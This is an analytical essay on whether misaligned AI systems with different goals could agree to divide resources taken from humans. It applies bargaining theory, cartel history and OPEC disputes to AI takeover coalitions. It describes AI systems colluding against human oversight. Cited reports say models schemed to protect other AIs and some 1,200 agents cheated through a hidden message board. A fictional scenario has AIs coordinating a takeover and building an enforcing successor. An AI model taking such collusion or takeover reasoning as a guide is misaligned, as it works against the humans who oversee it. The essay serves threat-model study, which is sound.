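# Could AI systems with different goals agree on how to divide what they took from humans?

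## What the AI systems would have to agree on

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Writers on the subject often imagine a single such system that becomes strong enough to take control from humans by itself. But several companies or countries might build systems of roughly equal ability, and more than one might turn out misaligned, each with its own goals. These systems might be able to take control and resources from humans only by working together. They would then have to divide what they took, because resources that one system uses for its own goals are no longer available for another's.

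Economists and political scientists have long studied the difficulty of agreeing on a division among human parties, such as companies that fix prices and states that negotiate treaties. It matters for AI because some proposals for controlling advanced systems depend on misaligned systems failing to cooperate. The essay *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* disputes the reasoning behind these proposals, which is that systems misaligned with humans are probably misaligned with each other too, so humans could have them supervise one another and make each better off exposing a plot than joining it. The essay argues that powerful rivals often combine against weaker parties, as when colonial powers with a long history of bloodshed between them still coordinated to enslave native tribes. It attributes this to communication, since the rivals negotiated with each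 other far more often, and with far better understanding, than either did with the people whose land they wanted. The analogy has some force, though colonial powers also fought wars over who got which territory.

There is some evidence that current AI systems will side with each other. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that when researchers asked models to write out their reasoning on a scratch pad and told them nobody would monitor it, the models worked out how to help other AIs. Greenblatt (2026), of the safety organisation Redwood Research, describes about 1,200 agents in separate test environments that used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat. Neither case seems to have involved anything that one system could gain only at another's expense, so they are evidence about whether AI systems will act together, but hardly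 any evidence about whether they will share.

Such behaviour is usually called collusion. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) apply the term to AI agents that cooperate in an undesired way. They write that among firms it usually means a coordinated departure from the rules that benefits the participants at the expense of others. Collusion can be explicit, with messages and agreed terms, or tacit, where each party watches what the others do and matches it. AIs could conceivably collude in either way, but dividing everything humans own would mean settling many more details than fixing a price does, and it is hard to see how they could agree on them without some explicit communication.

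### An example with two AIs

Suppose there are 100 units of resources. Two misaligned systems, A and B, hold 5 units each, and humans hold the other 90. A party's fallback (bargaining theory calls it the disagreement point) is what it gets if it reaches no agreement, so A and B each have a fallback of 5. If they try to take control together, they succeed with probability 0.6 and have all 100 units between them. If they fail, they both end up with nothing. Suppose also that each system values resources in proportion to their amount, so that 20 units are worth twice as much to it as 10.

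A share of *s* units after a victory is then worth 0.6 × *s* to A when it decides whether to join. A gains from joining if this is more than 5, so it needs a share above 8.3 units. The same holds for B, so B prefers to stay out if A's share is above 91.7 units. The bargaining range is the set of divisions that every party prefers to its fallback, and here it runs from 8.3 to 91.7 units for A.

The collusive gain is what the members of a coalition get by acting together, beyond what they would get without the agreement. A and B together expect 0.6 × 100 = 60 units from the attempt and give up fallbacks of 10, so their collusive gain is 50 expected units. How much of it goes to each depends entirely on the split:

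| Split after victory (A / B) | Expected units (A / B) | Gain over fallback (A / B) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 30 / 30 | 25 / 25 |
| 70 / 30 | 42 / 18 | 37 / 13 |
| 90 / 10 | 54 / 6 | 49 / 1 |

A range this wide makes a deal possible even if A and B badly misjudge their chances, because many splits would still beat doing nothing. It also leaves them a lot to disagree about. Moving ten units from one system to the other shifts 6 expected units, which is more than either owns at the start, and the range gives no reason to choose one split within it over another.

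James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* uses a similar example. Two parties can divide $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so any division that gives each more than $30 leaves both better off than war. That range exists because an agreement saves the cost of fighting, whereas A and B have a range because they hope to take 90 units from a third party. Disliking risk makes Fearon's parties readier to settle, since they gamble only if they fail to agree. It would make A and B each demand a larger share before joining, since agreeing commits them to a gamble.

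The range of splits both systems would accept depends heavily on the chance of success. If that chance were 0.1 instead of 0.6, each system would need 50 units to match its fallback. An even split would be the only one acceptable to both, and neither would gain from it.

### Acting, sharing and enforcing

AI systems that agreed to act together would still have to agree on how to divide what they took and how to enforce that division. In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a fictional scenario that its author developed with the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, the systems reach these agreements months apart. In October 2027 of the story, a misaligned American system, Agent-4, makes contact with the leading Chinese system by letting Chinese hackers steal a copy of Agent-4. The Chinese system, later named Deep-2, is also misaligned, and the two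 decide to cooperate almost immediately. They combine their copies into one interdependent organisation so that neither can easily defect.

The two systems don't discuss exact shares until December. By then they put their chance of a takeover at 10%, and they approach Elara-3, an American system that is loyal to its developers, with an offer to leave Earth alone in return for most of the rest of the universe. The negotiators give 50% of space to Deep-2, 25% to Agent-4 and 25% to Elara-3 on behalf of the United States and its allies. Setting up enforcement takes about another year. The three systems design a new AI, Consensus-1, to uphold the agreement, and governments have to shut down roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power until factories have made enough chips that can run only Consensus-1. The narrative treats enforcement as the harder problem, covering it in several paragraphs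 and the bargaining in one sentence.

*A Common-Sense Case* has the division happen even later. The systems first get rid of humanity, then build a joint successor, a new AI that several AIs construct to serve an agreed mixture of their goals or to enforce their agreement. They would give it all their resources, and its values would be a weighted sum of theirs. But somebody has to choose the weights. Weighting A's goals at 0.7 and B's at 0.3 is another way to divide the spoils, and B has the same reason to object to it as to a split of 70 units to 30.

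Putting the question off can still be rational. In the example, A can join without knowing whether it will get 30 or 60 units, as long as it expects to end up with more than 8.3. But A cannot safely join if B can decide the division alone afterwards.

### When a quarrel could break the coalition

If A and B cannot agree on shares before they act, both stay at their fallbacks and humans keep their 90 units. This is the only stage at which a disagreement prevents the attempt altogether. The protection may be temporary, since both systems still have the same goals and could return to the plan once one of them concedes. It could last longer if humans used the delay to bid for one system's help against the other.

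A quarrel during the attempt is more dangerous. B might demand better terms once A has exposed itself and can no longer withdraw, and A might respond by withholding its part of the work. The attempt would then be less likely to succeed and humans might keep control, but an attack would already have begun. By this stage, the systems in the AI Futures Project scenario have access to drones, missiles and engineered viruses, and an attempt with such weapons could kill a great many people even if it failed. If A and B foresaw that a quarrel during the attempt would cut their chance of success from 0.6 to 0.3, each would want at least 16.7 units at the outset. The bargaining range would narrow to 16.7–83.3 units, which is still most of the prize.

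A war between A and B after humans have lost would not help humans, because A and B would already hold all 100 units and fighting over them would return none. One reader of *A Common-Sense Case* compares such a coalition to the Axis powers of the Second World War, which allied out of necessity and would almost certainly have fought each other had they won, with little benefit to their victims.

Two systems can be certain that they will betray each other and still both prefer to remove humans first. Suppose A and B both expect to fight after their victory, in a war that destroys half of the resources and leaves the rest to the winner. With an even chance of winning, each expects 0.6 × 0.5 × 50 = 15 units from joining the attempt, three times its fallback. A would stay out only if it put its chance of winning the later war below about one in six. The prospect of this war therefore prevents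 the coalition only if one system expects to do very badly afterwards and the other can't credibly reassure it. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal both sides want fails because one side will later have the ability and a reason to break it.

Rivalry among victorious AIs could do humans some good under narrow conditions. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson considers misaligned superintelligences that compete for what humans produce. If people can move from one system's territory to another's, each system limits what it takes, because taking everything would drive people away and cut off its future income. The argument applies only if humans still produce something of value and can leave. In the example they own nothing, and it is unclear what they could offer. A and B could also agree to close their borders to each other's humans.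 By Thompson's reasoning, people would then be worse off if the agreement held than if it broke down.

### Bargaining or enforcement

People disagree about what would make cooperation between AIs hard. One view is that deciding how to split the benefit is a main obstacle for humans and would be for AIs too. Children fight over a toy and couples argue over the dishes, even though almost any settlement would be better than the fight. Even if advanced AIs surpass humans at every task, including bargaining, that does not explain why they would find it easier to reach an agreement when the other side is just as capable. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* likewise treats bargaining failure as a problem that might persist even among aligned superintelligent agents.

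The opposing view is that people can often recognize a good deal but can't enforce it. Large companies lose a lot to shirking and infighting, and no contract can make everyone stop. The same problem can explain war. Suppose a strong country would defeat a weaker one nine times out of ten, at a cost of $1 trillion to each. They could roll a ten-sided die with the same odds instead and save the money. But if the strong country loses the roll, it can attack anyway, so the weak country's chance of being conquered rises from 90% to 99% and it has no reason to agree to the die. AIs might solve this problem by inspecting each other's code, or by building a joint successor and handing their resources to it, for which humans have no close equivalent. On this view, easy enforcement would remove most of the difficulty of cooperating, whether or not bargaining got easier.

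AIs may not be good at enforcing an agreement. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* compares AIs reading each other's source code to humans trying to cooperate by looking at each other's MRI scans. A neural network's goals may not be stored in a form that another system could read or merge with its own, and methods for interpreting networks would have to improve a great deal before AIs could do either.

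The two difficulties also affect each other. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) models two states that first hold out over which of two deals to adopt and then have to keep the one they chose. If neither deal is enforceable, the states have no reason to bargain seriously, since they can concede anything and ignore it later. Lopsided deals are harder to enforce between equally powerful states, because the side with the worse terms has more to gain from breaking them. A 90 to 10 split between A and B would have this weakness, because B gains only one expected unit from it and would leave the coalition for a small gain.

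If both deals are enforceable, the states have something worth holding out for. When neither gives way at once, the expected time until agreement is

T = (x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

where x and y are the values of the two deals to the first state, r is the yearly rate at which both states discount the future, and c₁ and c₂ are their yearly costs of having no agreement. With deals worth 0.7 and 0.3 and costs of 0.1 each, a discount rate of 10% gives an expected delay of 5 years. At a rate of 1% it is 50 years. Parties that care more about the future find an agreement easier to keep, but they also lose less by waiting and gain more from better terms, so they hold out longer. The model allows only two possible deals, and Fearon grants that most real issues can be divided much more finely.

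The result suggests that good enforcement would not be enough for AIs to reach agreement. If two systems could bind themselves permanently, the shares they agreed on might last as long as there were resources to use, so each would have reason to hold out for a better deal. They might not have time to hold out, though. In the scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 need to agree quickly because the United States has more computing power and would soon make Elara-3 far stronger than either of them.

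## How cartels divide their profits, and what breaks them

A cartel is a group of firms that agree to compete less, usually by selling less and charging more. Like A and B, its members have to divide what they gain by colluding. They usually do this in secret and without a court to enforce the agreement. Much of the evidence on whether rivals can agree on shares under these conditions comes from cartels, because competition authorities have published many cartels' internal records.

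### Two firms with different costs

Two identical firms can strike a bargain fairly easily, because both want the same price and an equal split is the obvious one. Firms with different costs disagree about how much to produce in total and about who should produce it. *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* (Martin, Normann and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in a market with two firms, and one of its cases is simple enough to work through by hand.

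The firms sell the same product. If they produce Q units between them, each unit sells for p = 91 − Q. One firm can make a unit for 10 and the other for 28. When they compete, each chooses the output that earns it the most given what the other produces. A firm with unit cost c, facing a rival with unit cost d, then produces

q = (91 − 2c + d) / 3

The cheap firm therefore makes (91 − 20 + 28) / 3 = 33 units and the costly firm makes 15, which gives a price of 91 − 48 = 43. The cheap firm earns 33 on each of its 33 units, or 1,089, and the costly firm earns 15 on each of its 15, or 225. These profits are the firms' fallbacks.

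The two firms could earn more together if the costly firm shut down. The cheap firm would then make 40.5 units, sell them at 50.5 each and earn 1,640, which is 326 more than the two earn in total by competing. But the costly firm would lose its profit of 225, so it would refuse unless the cheap firm offered a side payment, a transfer from one cartel member to another that makes up for an unequal allocation. The costly firm would need at least 225, and the cheap firm would pay at most 551, the difference between 1,640 and the 1,089 it earns by competing. Any payment between 225 and 551 leaves both firms better off than competition.

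Firms often avoid side payments because they leave a paper trail for the authorities. Without them, each firm profits only from its own sales. Suppose the two firms agree to keep the market shares they have under competition, 33 to 15, and only have to settle their total output. The low-cost firm would want 40.5 units. The high-cost firm would want 31.5, because its margins are thinner and it would rather sell fewer units at a higher price.

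| Arrangement | Price | Cheap firm's profit | Costly firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 43 | 1,089 | 225 |
| Cheap firm produces alone, no payment | 50.5 | 1,640 | 0 |
| Cheap firm produces alone and pays 400 | 50.5 | 1,240 | 400 |
| Competitive shares, total chosen by cheap firm | 50.5 | 1,128 | 285 |
| Competitive shares, total chosen by costly firm | 59.5 | 1,072 | 310 |

The last arrangement leaves the cheap firm worse off than competition. Two firms can therefore agree on their shares and still have no deal.

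They could also adjust the shares. The best they can do is a point on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which no party can gain without another losing. If the costly firm is to earn a profit of π, it has to sell π / (p − 28) units, and the cheap firm sells the rest. The cheap firm's profit is then

(p − 10) × (91 − p − π / (p − 28))

and the firms look for the price that makes this as large as possible. If the costly firm earns just its fallback of 225, the best price is about 53.6 and the cheap firm earns 1,247. Its gain over competition is at most 158, about half of what it could gain with side payments. Each further unit of profit for the costly firm costs the cheap firm about 1.7, because production moves to the factory where it is more expensive.

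Taking turns works somewhat better. If the cheap firm had the market to itself 70% of the time and the costly firm had it for the other 30%, they would average 1,148 and 298. If both produced at once and the costly firm still earned 298, the cheap firm could earn at most 1,124. Equal turns would fail because the cheap firm would average 820, less than it would earn by competing. Any rotation also requires the firm that waits to trust the other to step aside later.

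Misaligned AIs might face the easier version of this problem. In the example with A and B, either system can hand resources to the other without loss, so a transfer can correct any lopsided allocation. Energy and computing power can probably be transferred with little loss. Control of a weapons system or a government may be harder to divide, and the system that held it might have to give the other system something else in return.

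### Cartel theory for unequal members

Most economists expect cost differences between firms to make collusion harder. Miklós-Thal (2008), in *Optimal Collusion under Cost Asymmetry*, gives three reasons. The firms prefer different prices and have no obvious compromise. An efficient firm already earns good profits under competition, so it has less reason to join. If it does join, it may gain more from cheating and have less to fear from retaliation.

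In the duopoly, every price on the Pareto frontier that both firms would accept is above 50.5, the low-cost firm's monopoly price. Harrington (1991), in *The Determination of Price and Output Quotas in a Heterogeneous Cartel*, found the same pattern in a model where members bargain over price and quotas but can choose only terms they would have reason to keep. The low-cost firm therefore has to accept a higher price than it wants and give up some sales, and it could fix both at once by cheating.

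This suggests that a cartel should look at each member's temptation to cheat when it sets the shares. The calculation is simple if the firms compete on price and can punish a cheat by driving its later profits down to zero. A firm with a share s of the market can slightly undercut the agreed price and take all the sales for one period, after which it earns nothing. Let δ be what a unit of profit next period is worth to it now. Staying in the cartel is at least as good as cheating if

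s / (1 − δ) ≥ 1, or s ≥ 1 − δ

A firm that values next period's profit at 80% of this period's needs at least a fifth of the market to keep to the agreement. Two firms can share equally as long as both value next period's profit at least half as much as this period's. As Miklós-Thal points out, this condition doesn't depend on the firms' costs, so a cost advantage doesn't by itself prevent collusion. Costs do matter when the cartel's price is above the one the lower-cost firm would choose for itself. That firm can then cheat by cutting its price to the level it prefers, which also wins it the other firm's customers, so it needs a larger share to keep to the agreement.

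A party may join for a share that is too small to keep it from cheating. In this model, a high-cost firm earns nothing under competition, so it would join for almost any share, but it would cheat at the first opportunity if it got less than 1 − δ. A and B would face the same problem if one of them could take more than its share after a victory. B would join for 8.3 units, but that might be far too little to make it keep the agreement.

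Miklós-Thal finds that when cartel members can pay each other, differences in cost generally make collusion easier rather than harder, because the most efficient firm can produce more and pay the others to stay inactive. Some cartels have made such payments despite the legal risk. Dairies in Florida paid each other not to bid for school milk contracts. In New York, an undercover detective posing as the head of a rubbish-collection firm paid more than $790,000 in dues to the hauliers' associations and compensation to other firms.

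When firms differ in size, a cartel may also leave some of them out. Bos and Harrington (2010), in *Endogenous cartel formation with heterogeneous firms*, model firms with the same costs but different capacities, where cartel members divide their sales in proportion to capacity. A firm that joins has to cut its output, which raises the price for everyone. A small firm's cut hardly affects the price, so it does better by staying outside, charging slightly less than the cartel and selling all it can make. If the firms are patient enough, there is always a stable cartel made up of the largest ones. Bos and Harrington also cite a study of 54 well-known international cartels, 53 of which left out at least some producers.

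Members can come and go without ending a cartel. *Membership, Stability and Internal Institutions in European Cartels* (Havell, 2015) examined cartels that the European Commission ruled against between 2001 and 2011. It found that cartels whose membership changed were less likely to break down in any given period than those with a fixed membership. Small firms in large cartels were the most likely to join late or leave early. Havell interprets this as evidence that firms can tell when a cartel is strong enough to survive without them.

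For AIs, this means a takeover would not require every misaligned system to agree on a division. A few of the strongest could make a deal among themselves. But a weak AI would have less reason to stay out than a small firm does. A small firm outside a cartel still benefits from the higher price, whereas the winners of a takeover could seize the resources of any system that had not joined.

### A laboratory test

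In *Collusion and bargaining in asymmetric Cournot duopoly*, Fischer and Normann (2018) had people play two firms with different costs, in a market like the one above and without side payments. When the players could not communicate, they failed to cooperate and produced about as much as competing firms would. When they could communicate, they did better, but the high-cost firms gained at the expense of the low-cost ones, and standard bargaining theories did not predict the results well.

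The split also depended on how the players got their roles. In some sessions they competed to be the low-cost firm, and in others the experimenters assigned the role at random. Low-cost firms earned more when their players had won the role. The costs were the same either way, so the players seem to have treated an earned advantage as a better claim to profit. It is hard to tell whether AIs would do the same. The result on communication probably applies to AIs more readily, and it suggests that they too would struggle to agree on a division without communicating.

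### How long real cartels last

In 1964 the economist George Stigler argued that cartel members would secretly undercut each other until their agreement collapsed. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) surveyed the evidence collected since then and found that many cartels survive for years. Average lifetimes in large-sample studies range from 3.7 years, for international cartels between the world wars, to 10 years, for 40 Japanese export cartels that had their government's support. The study that found the 3.7-year average counted a major reorganisation as the end of a cartel.

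They also compared detailed histories of cartels in nineteen industries. These cartels formed and broke up fifty times in all, with a median life of six years. Some lasted less than a year, while the De Beers diamond cartel lasted a century before its first breakdown. In one study they cite, about 60% of new American firms closed within five years, so cartels may be no more fragile than other business ventures.

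*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The median cartel lasted seven years and the average was 8.1. The average for all cartels is probably lower, because investigators may never notice one that falls apart in a few months.

### Cheating, outsiders and failed bargaining

Many studies do not separate cheating from disagreement over terms. In four samples of international cartels, these two causes together account for between 24% and 59% of the breakdowns. They are different problems, though. A member that cheats is breaking terms that it accepted, whereas one that demands a larger quota is refusing the terms. The histories of the nineteen industries make it possible to separate the two:

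| Main cause of breakdown | Share of the fifty episodes |
|---|---|
| Entry by outside firms | Just over a third |
| Failure to agree on terms | About a quarter |
| War | About 15% |
| Legal action | A little over 10% |
| Cheating | Under 10% (three episodes) |

The rest had no recorded cause or were still running. Bargaining problems troubled almost every cartel in the sample, even though they ended only about a quarter of the episodes. They usually arose when conditions changed and the old terms no longer suited everyone. For example, a new producer might ask to join, and the existing members would have to give up some sales to make room. If a cartel broke down because its members couldn't agree on new quotas, Levenstein and Suslow counted that as a bargaining failure. Some price wars that look like punishment for cheating, including several in the bromine and tea industries, were fights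 over terms.

Antitrust authorities, however, ended nearly 80% of the 81 cartels convicted since 1990, and only about one in six broke up because of cheating or competition from outsiders before authorities intervened. But an investigation can begin with a quarrel. In February 2005 the members of a wax cartel met at a hotel in Hamburg and failed to agree on prices. The next month Shell reported the cartel to the European Commission in return for leniency. The case is counted among those ended by authorities, although the members' bargaining had failed first.

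Disputes over how to divide profits are therefore a danger to cartels, but members usually resolve them, and outsiders have broken up more of the well-documented cartels than these disputes have. When the producer Løgstør refused the terms that ABB, the largest firm, proposed to a cartel in insulated pipes, prices in the main markets fell by 20%, but the firms kept meeting.

This evidence comes almost entirely from cartels that reached some agreement. Firms that talked for a few months and could not settle on shares would have left few records, yet they are the closest parallel to a coalition of AIs that fails before it acts. Agreement cannot be extremely rare, since the US Department of Justice prosecuted more than 500 cartels between 1961 and 2013, according to *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015). But nobody knows how many attempts failed for each one that succeeded.

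### How cartels set and adjust shares

The citric acid cartel of the 1990s shows that an agreement may need little bargaining. The four largest European producers met in Basel in March 1991, fixed prices and gave each firm a share of world output. They also assigned 5% to a fifth company, Cerestar, which was not at the meeting and did not learn about the arrangement until February 1992. According to Havell, Cerestar accepted the 5% three months later and owed no compensation for the months before because its output was already close enough to that share.

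The citric acid cartel checked sales against quotas every six months. A firm that had sold too much had to buy citric acid from one that had sold too little. This removed most of the benefit of overselling and let firms correct honest mistakes without accusing anyone. The vitamin A cartel had a similar rule, and it also expected a firm running ahead of its quota to slow its sales during the year. About a third of the 81 convicted cartels had formal compensation schemes, and they were significantly less likely to break up. Only 19% are known to have carried out punishments, and those cartels were more likely to break up. Firms would mostly need to punish when an agreement was already failing, so this doesn't prove that punishment weakens a cartel.

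Jungbunzlauer, one of the smaller members of the citric acid cartel, repeatedly cheated on the agreement, and Chinese producers outside the cartel took a growing share of the market. The leading firms thought the agreement was slowly coming to an end when American investigators looking into another cartel found evidence of it in 1995.

Eighty percent of the convicted cartels divided up territories or customers. This makes violations easy for members to see. Hoffmann-La Roche, the largest producer of vitamin B2, knew that only one other member manufactured it in Japan, so it could check that firm's exports in the Japanese government's trade statistics. National borders also give firms an obvious way to divide territories. Other cartels have set quotas in proportion to production capacity, as Norwegian cement producers did.

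The American electrical equipment cartel of the 1950s took turns winning orders for switchgear, which customers bought often and in small amounts. A formula known as the "phases of the moon" determined which firm would win each order, and the winner changed every two weeks. This did not work for turbine generators, because a single order could make up a whole year's sales, so the firms had to negotiate those orders case by case. A takeover would be more like the turbine orders, at least at first, since the AIs would be dividing one enormous prize and could not promise the loser the next one.

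### Disputes over baselines in OPEC

OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, is a cartel of governments. Levenstein and Suslow leave it out of their surveys because states pursue political influence and economic stability as well as profit, and because they enforce agreements differently from companies. For the same reasons, OPEC may be a better guide to how AIs would behave than a cartel of chemical companies.

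OPEC and its allies have often limited production by cutting each member's output from a baseline, a reference level meant to reflect what that country can produce. A higher baseline means a higher quota, so members compete for shares by arguing over baselines. In July 2021 the United Arab Emirates held up an agreement on output because its baseline of about 3.2 million barrels a day did not reflect its recent investment in new capacity. It asked for 3.8 million. Its complaint led to a deal that raised its baseline to 3.5 million from May 2022 and also raised the baselines of Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iraq and Kuwait.

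Angola had the opposite problem. Its production had been falling for years, and the group cut its quota for 2024 to 1.11 million barrels a day. Angola rejected the figure, announced its exit from OPEC in December 2023, and left the next month. The other members carried on without it, much as Havell's findings on small firms would suggest. Baselines have to follow changes in strength to keep strong members from leaving, but each revision reduces the share of members that are getting weaker.

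### How far the comparison extends to AIs

Like a coalition of AIs, most cartels have to keep their agreements without outside help. Competition Policy International's *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* notes that before price-fixing became widely illegal, some firms published their cartel contracts, which a national court might have enforced. Modern cartels can't rely on courts, so they depend on monitoring and compensation. Misaligned AIs plotting against humans would also have to hide from the authorities, whose role could be similar to that of antitrust agencies.

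Most cartels have time to correct their mistakes. Swedish brewers negotiated for about a decade, mostly without success, before they formed a cartel in 1894, and what they learned helped them build another in 1906 that lasted fifty years. AIs could try again after failed talks if humans had not noticed, but probably not after a failed attack. They would also have trouble making up for an unfair division of what they first took if whoever got more was then strong enough to refuse to compensate the others.

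Outsiders would be a greater threat early on. Before a takeover, a company might release a new system stronger than any member of the coalition, and the members would have to fight it or offer it a share. Afterwards, the winners could decide whether anyone built new AIs, which would largely remove the threat from outsiders, the most common cause of breakdown in the case histories.

The greatest difference is that firms in a cartel live under a state that prevents them from seizing each other's property. The costly firm in the duopoly can refuse a bad offer because it will still own its factory and can go back to earning 225. Suppose there were no law, and the cheap firm could destroy that factory at a cost of 200. Doing so would give it the whole market and a profit of 1,640 − 200 = 1,440 without any agreement, while the costly firm would get nothing. The cheap firm would therefore pay at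 most 200 to avoid the fight, and the costly firm would have to accept anything above zero. The range of possible payments would fall from 225–551 to 0–200.

One member of OPEC has invaded another partly over quotas. In July 1990 Iraq accused Kuwait of driving down the price of oil by producing more than its quota allowed. Iraq also owed Kuwait money and disputed Kuwait's use of an oil field on their border. In August it invaded and took over the country and its oil. A coalition led by the United States drove Iraq out in 1991. If one AI system attacked another after the two had defeated humans, there might be nobody left to intervene.

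## Which division counts as fair, and who decides

In the duopoly, the low-cost firm could pay the high-cost firm anything from 225 to 551 to stop producing, and both would earn more than by competing. They would still have to agree on a figure within this bargaining range. A division rule is a principle for choosing one. Economists have proposed several reasonable-sounding rules, and the choice among them determines who gets much of the collusive gain.

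### Four division rules

The best-known rule comes from the mathematician John Nash. The parties compare each possible division with their fallbacks and choose the one for which the product of their gains is largest. If x₁ and x₂ are what they get and d₁ and d₂ are their fallbacks, they maximise

(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂)

It isn't obvious why anyone should care about this product. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, arrived at it by listing conditions that an agreement between two rational and equally skilled bargainers should meet, and then proving that no other rule meets them all. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, sets them out as four axioms:

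- The parties waste nothing, so their division is on the Pareto frontier.
- If their situations are identical, they gain the same amount.
- Changing the units that measure either party's satisfaction makes no difference to the outcome.
- If some options turn out to be unavailable but the chosen division is still possible, the parties keep to it.

The proof starts by choosing units in which the division with the largest product of gains gives each party a gain of 1. If the gains from another division added up to more than 2, a lottery with a small chance of that division and otherwise the first would have a product above 1, which is impossible because 1 is the largest product. The real options therefore all fit inside a larger, symmetrical set in which the gains never add up to more than 2. Parties choosing from that larger set would each gain 1, since they waste nothing and their situations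 are identical. That division is also one of the real options, so they should still choose it when the extra options are removed.

When the parties can pay each other and value money in proportion to its amount, Nash's rule gives them equal gains. The two firms together earn 326 more by colluding, so each gets 163 more than its fallback, and the firm with higher costs ends up with 388.

The condition about unavailable options is the controversial one. Suppose two parties have to divide 100 units and get nothing if they fail. Nash's rule gives them 50 each. If it turns out that the second party cannot use more than 50, the rule still gives them 50 each. The second party then has everything it could have hoped for, while the first has only half. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different set of axioms. They dropped this condition and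 required instead that new options never make a party worse off if they leave the other party's best hope unchanged. The rule that follows gives each party a gain in proportion to the most it could hope to gain:

(x₁ − d₁) / (m₁ − d₁) = (x₂ − d₂) / (m₂ − d₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the parties' best hopes. In the example, the first party could hope for 100 and the second for 50, so they get 67 and 33.

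Martin and colleagues credit two simpler rules to Roth and Malouf's *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining* (1979). The first, equal relative gains, sets the parties' profits in proportion to their fallbacks, so x₁ / d₁ = x₂ / d₂. In the duopoly, this would raise both firms' profits by about 25%. The second, an equal split, ignores the fallbacks and sets x₁ = x₂.

| Rule | Costly firm gets | Cheap firm gets | Costly firm's part of the gain |
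|---|---|---|---|
| Equal relative gains | 281 | 1,359 | 17% |
| Nash | 388 | 1,252 | 50% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 415 | 1,225 | 58% |
| Equal split | 820 | 820 | Cheap firm refuses |

The low-cost firm would reject an equal split because it earns more, 1,089, by competing. The other three divisions fall within the bargaining range. Moving from equal relative gains to the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule shifts 134 from one firm to the other, about 41% of their combined gain from colluding.

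Firms that agreed on the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule could still disagree about what counts as a firm's best hope. The figure of 415 follows Martin and colleagues, who use the profit each firm would earn as a monopolist, which is 1,640 for the cheap firm and 992 for the costly one. Kıbrıs instead uses the most a party could get while the other still received its fallback. By that measure, each firm could hope to gain the whole 326, and the costly firm gets 388, the same as under Nash's rule.

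In the original example, A and B would have no reason to disagree, because they both have a fallback of 5 units and all four rules give each of them 50. Suppose instead that A started with 8 units and B with 2. The attempt would still have a 60% chance of success, so together they would expect 60 units, a gain of 50 over their fallbacks. Nash's rule would give each of them half of that gain, so B would expect 2 + 25 = 27 units, which means a share of 27 / 0.6 = 45 units after a victory. B would get 50 under an equal split and only 20 under equal relative gains. If B started with nothing, equal relative gains would give it nothing, even if A could not succeed without its help.

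### How power sets the shares

All of these rules except the equal split start from the parties' fallbacks, so a party with a better fallback gets a larger share. For AIs with no court to settle their disputes, the fallback may be a fight. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that each side's share should then depend on its chance of winning, a point he also finds in Fearon's work on war. He calls this "might makes right" and sees no way to avoid it.

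Suppose A and B have taken all 100 units and will fight if they can't agree on a division, in a war that would destroy half of the resources. If A has an 80% chance of winning, its fallback is 0.8 × 50 = 40 units and B's is 10. Equal relative gains would give A 80 units and B 20, which exactly matches their chances of winning. Under Nash's rule they share equally the 50 units that they save by not fighting, so A gets 65 and B gets 35. In general, if A wins with probability p and a war would destroy a fraction c of the resources, Nash's rule gives A a share of

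p × (1 − c) + c / 2

A's share is close to its chance of winning a war if the war would destroy little. The share approaches one half as war becomes more destructive, because military strength is worth less when less is left for the winner.

A party can therefore gain by improving its fallback before it bargains. If A raised its chance of winning from 50% to 80%, it would get another 15 units under Nash's rule and another 30 under equal relative gains. B has the same incentive, so both might put a lot of resources into weapons and end up with the shares they would have had anyway. If they armed themselves before a takeover, humans might also notice.

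Such spending can be a complete waste even for the pair as a whole. Suppose the costly firm in the duopoly cut its unit cost from 28 to 25. It would earn 289 instead of 225 if it competed, and under Nash's rule the cheap firm would have to pay it about 453 instead of 388. But the costly firm would still produce nothing under the agreement, so its lower unit cost would not raise the pair's total profit.

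Power can also affect when the parties are willing to settle. Tomasik thinks the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering could grow significantly, so he would not have it compromise early for too little. He compares this to a startup deciding whether to sell. Waiting can backfire. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010, and by 2012 the stock market valued it at less than that. Like Tomasik, an AI that expected to overtake its partner would want to wait, while the partner would want to settle at once.

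### AIs with different rules

Two AIs could know each other's strength perfectly and still disagree about how much it should count. The Center on Long-Term Risk has argued that such disagreements could lead to disaster. Its argument concerns AIs that act for different developers, whose failure to agree could mean a war that also harms humans. If misaligned AIs were deciding whether to attack humans, the same failure would protect humans.

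A bargain usually has many possible divisions, and reasonable rules pick different ones. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose B or S. If both choose B, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each, and if their choices differ they get nothing. Players who want the largest total should both choose B, while players who care most about whoever gets less should both choose S. Under Nash's rule, they should toss a coin to decide whether both choose B or both choose S, for average payoffs of 3 and 1.5.

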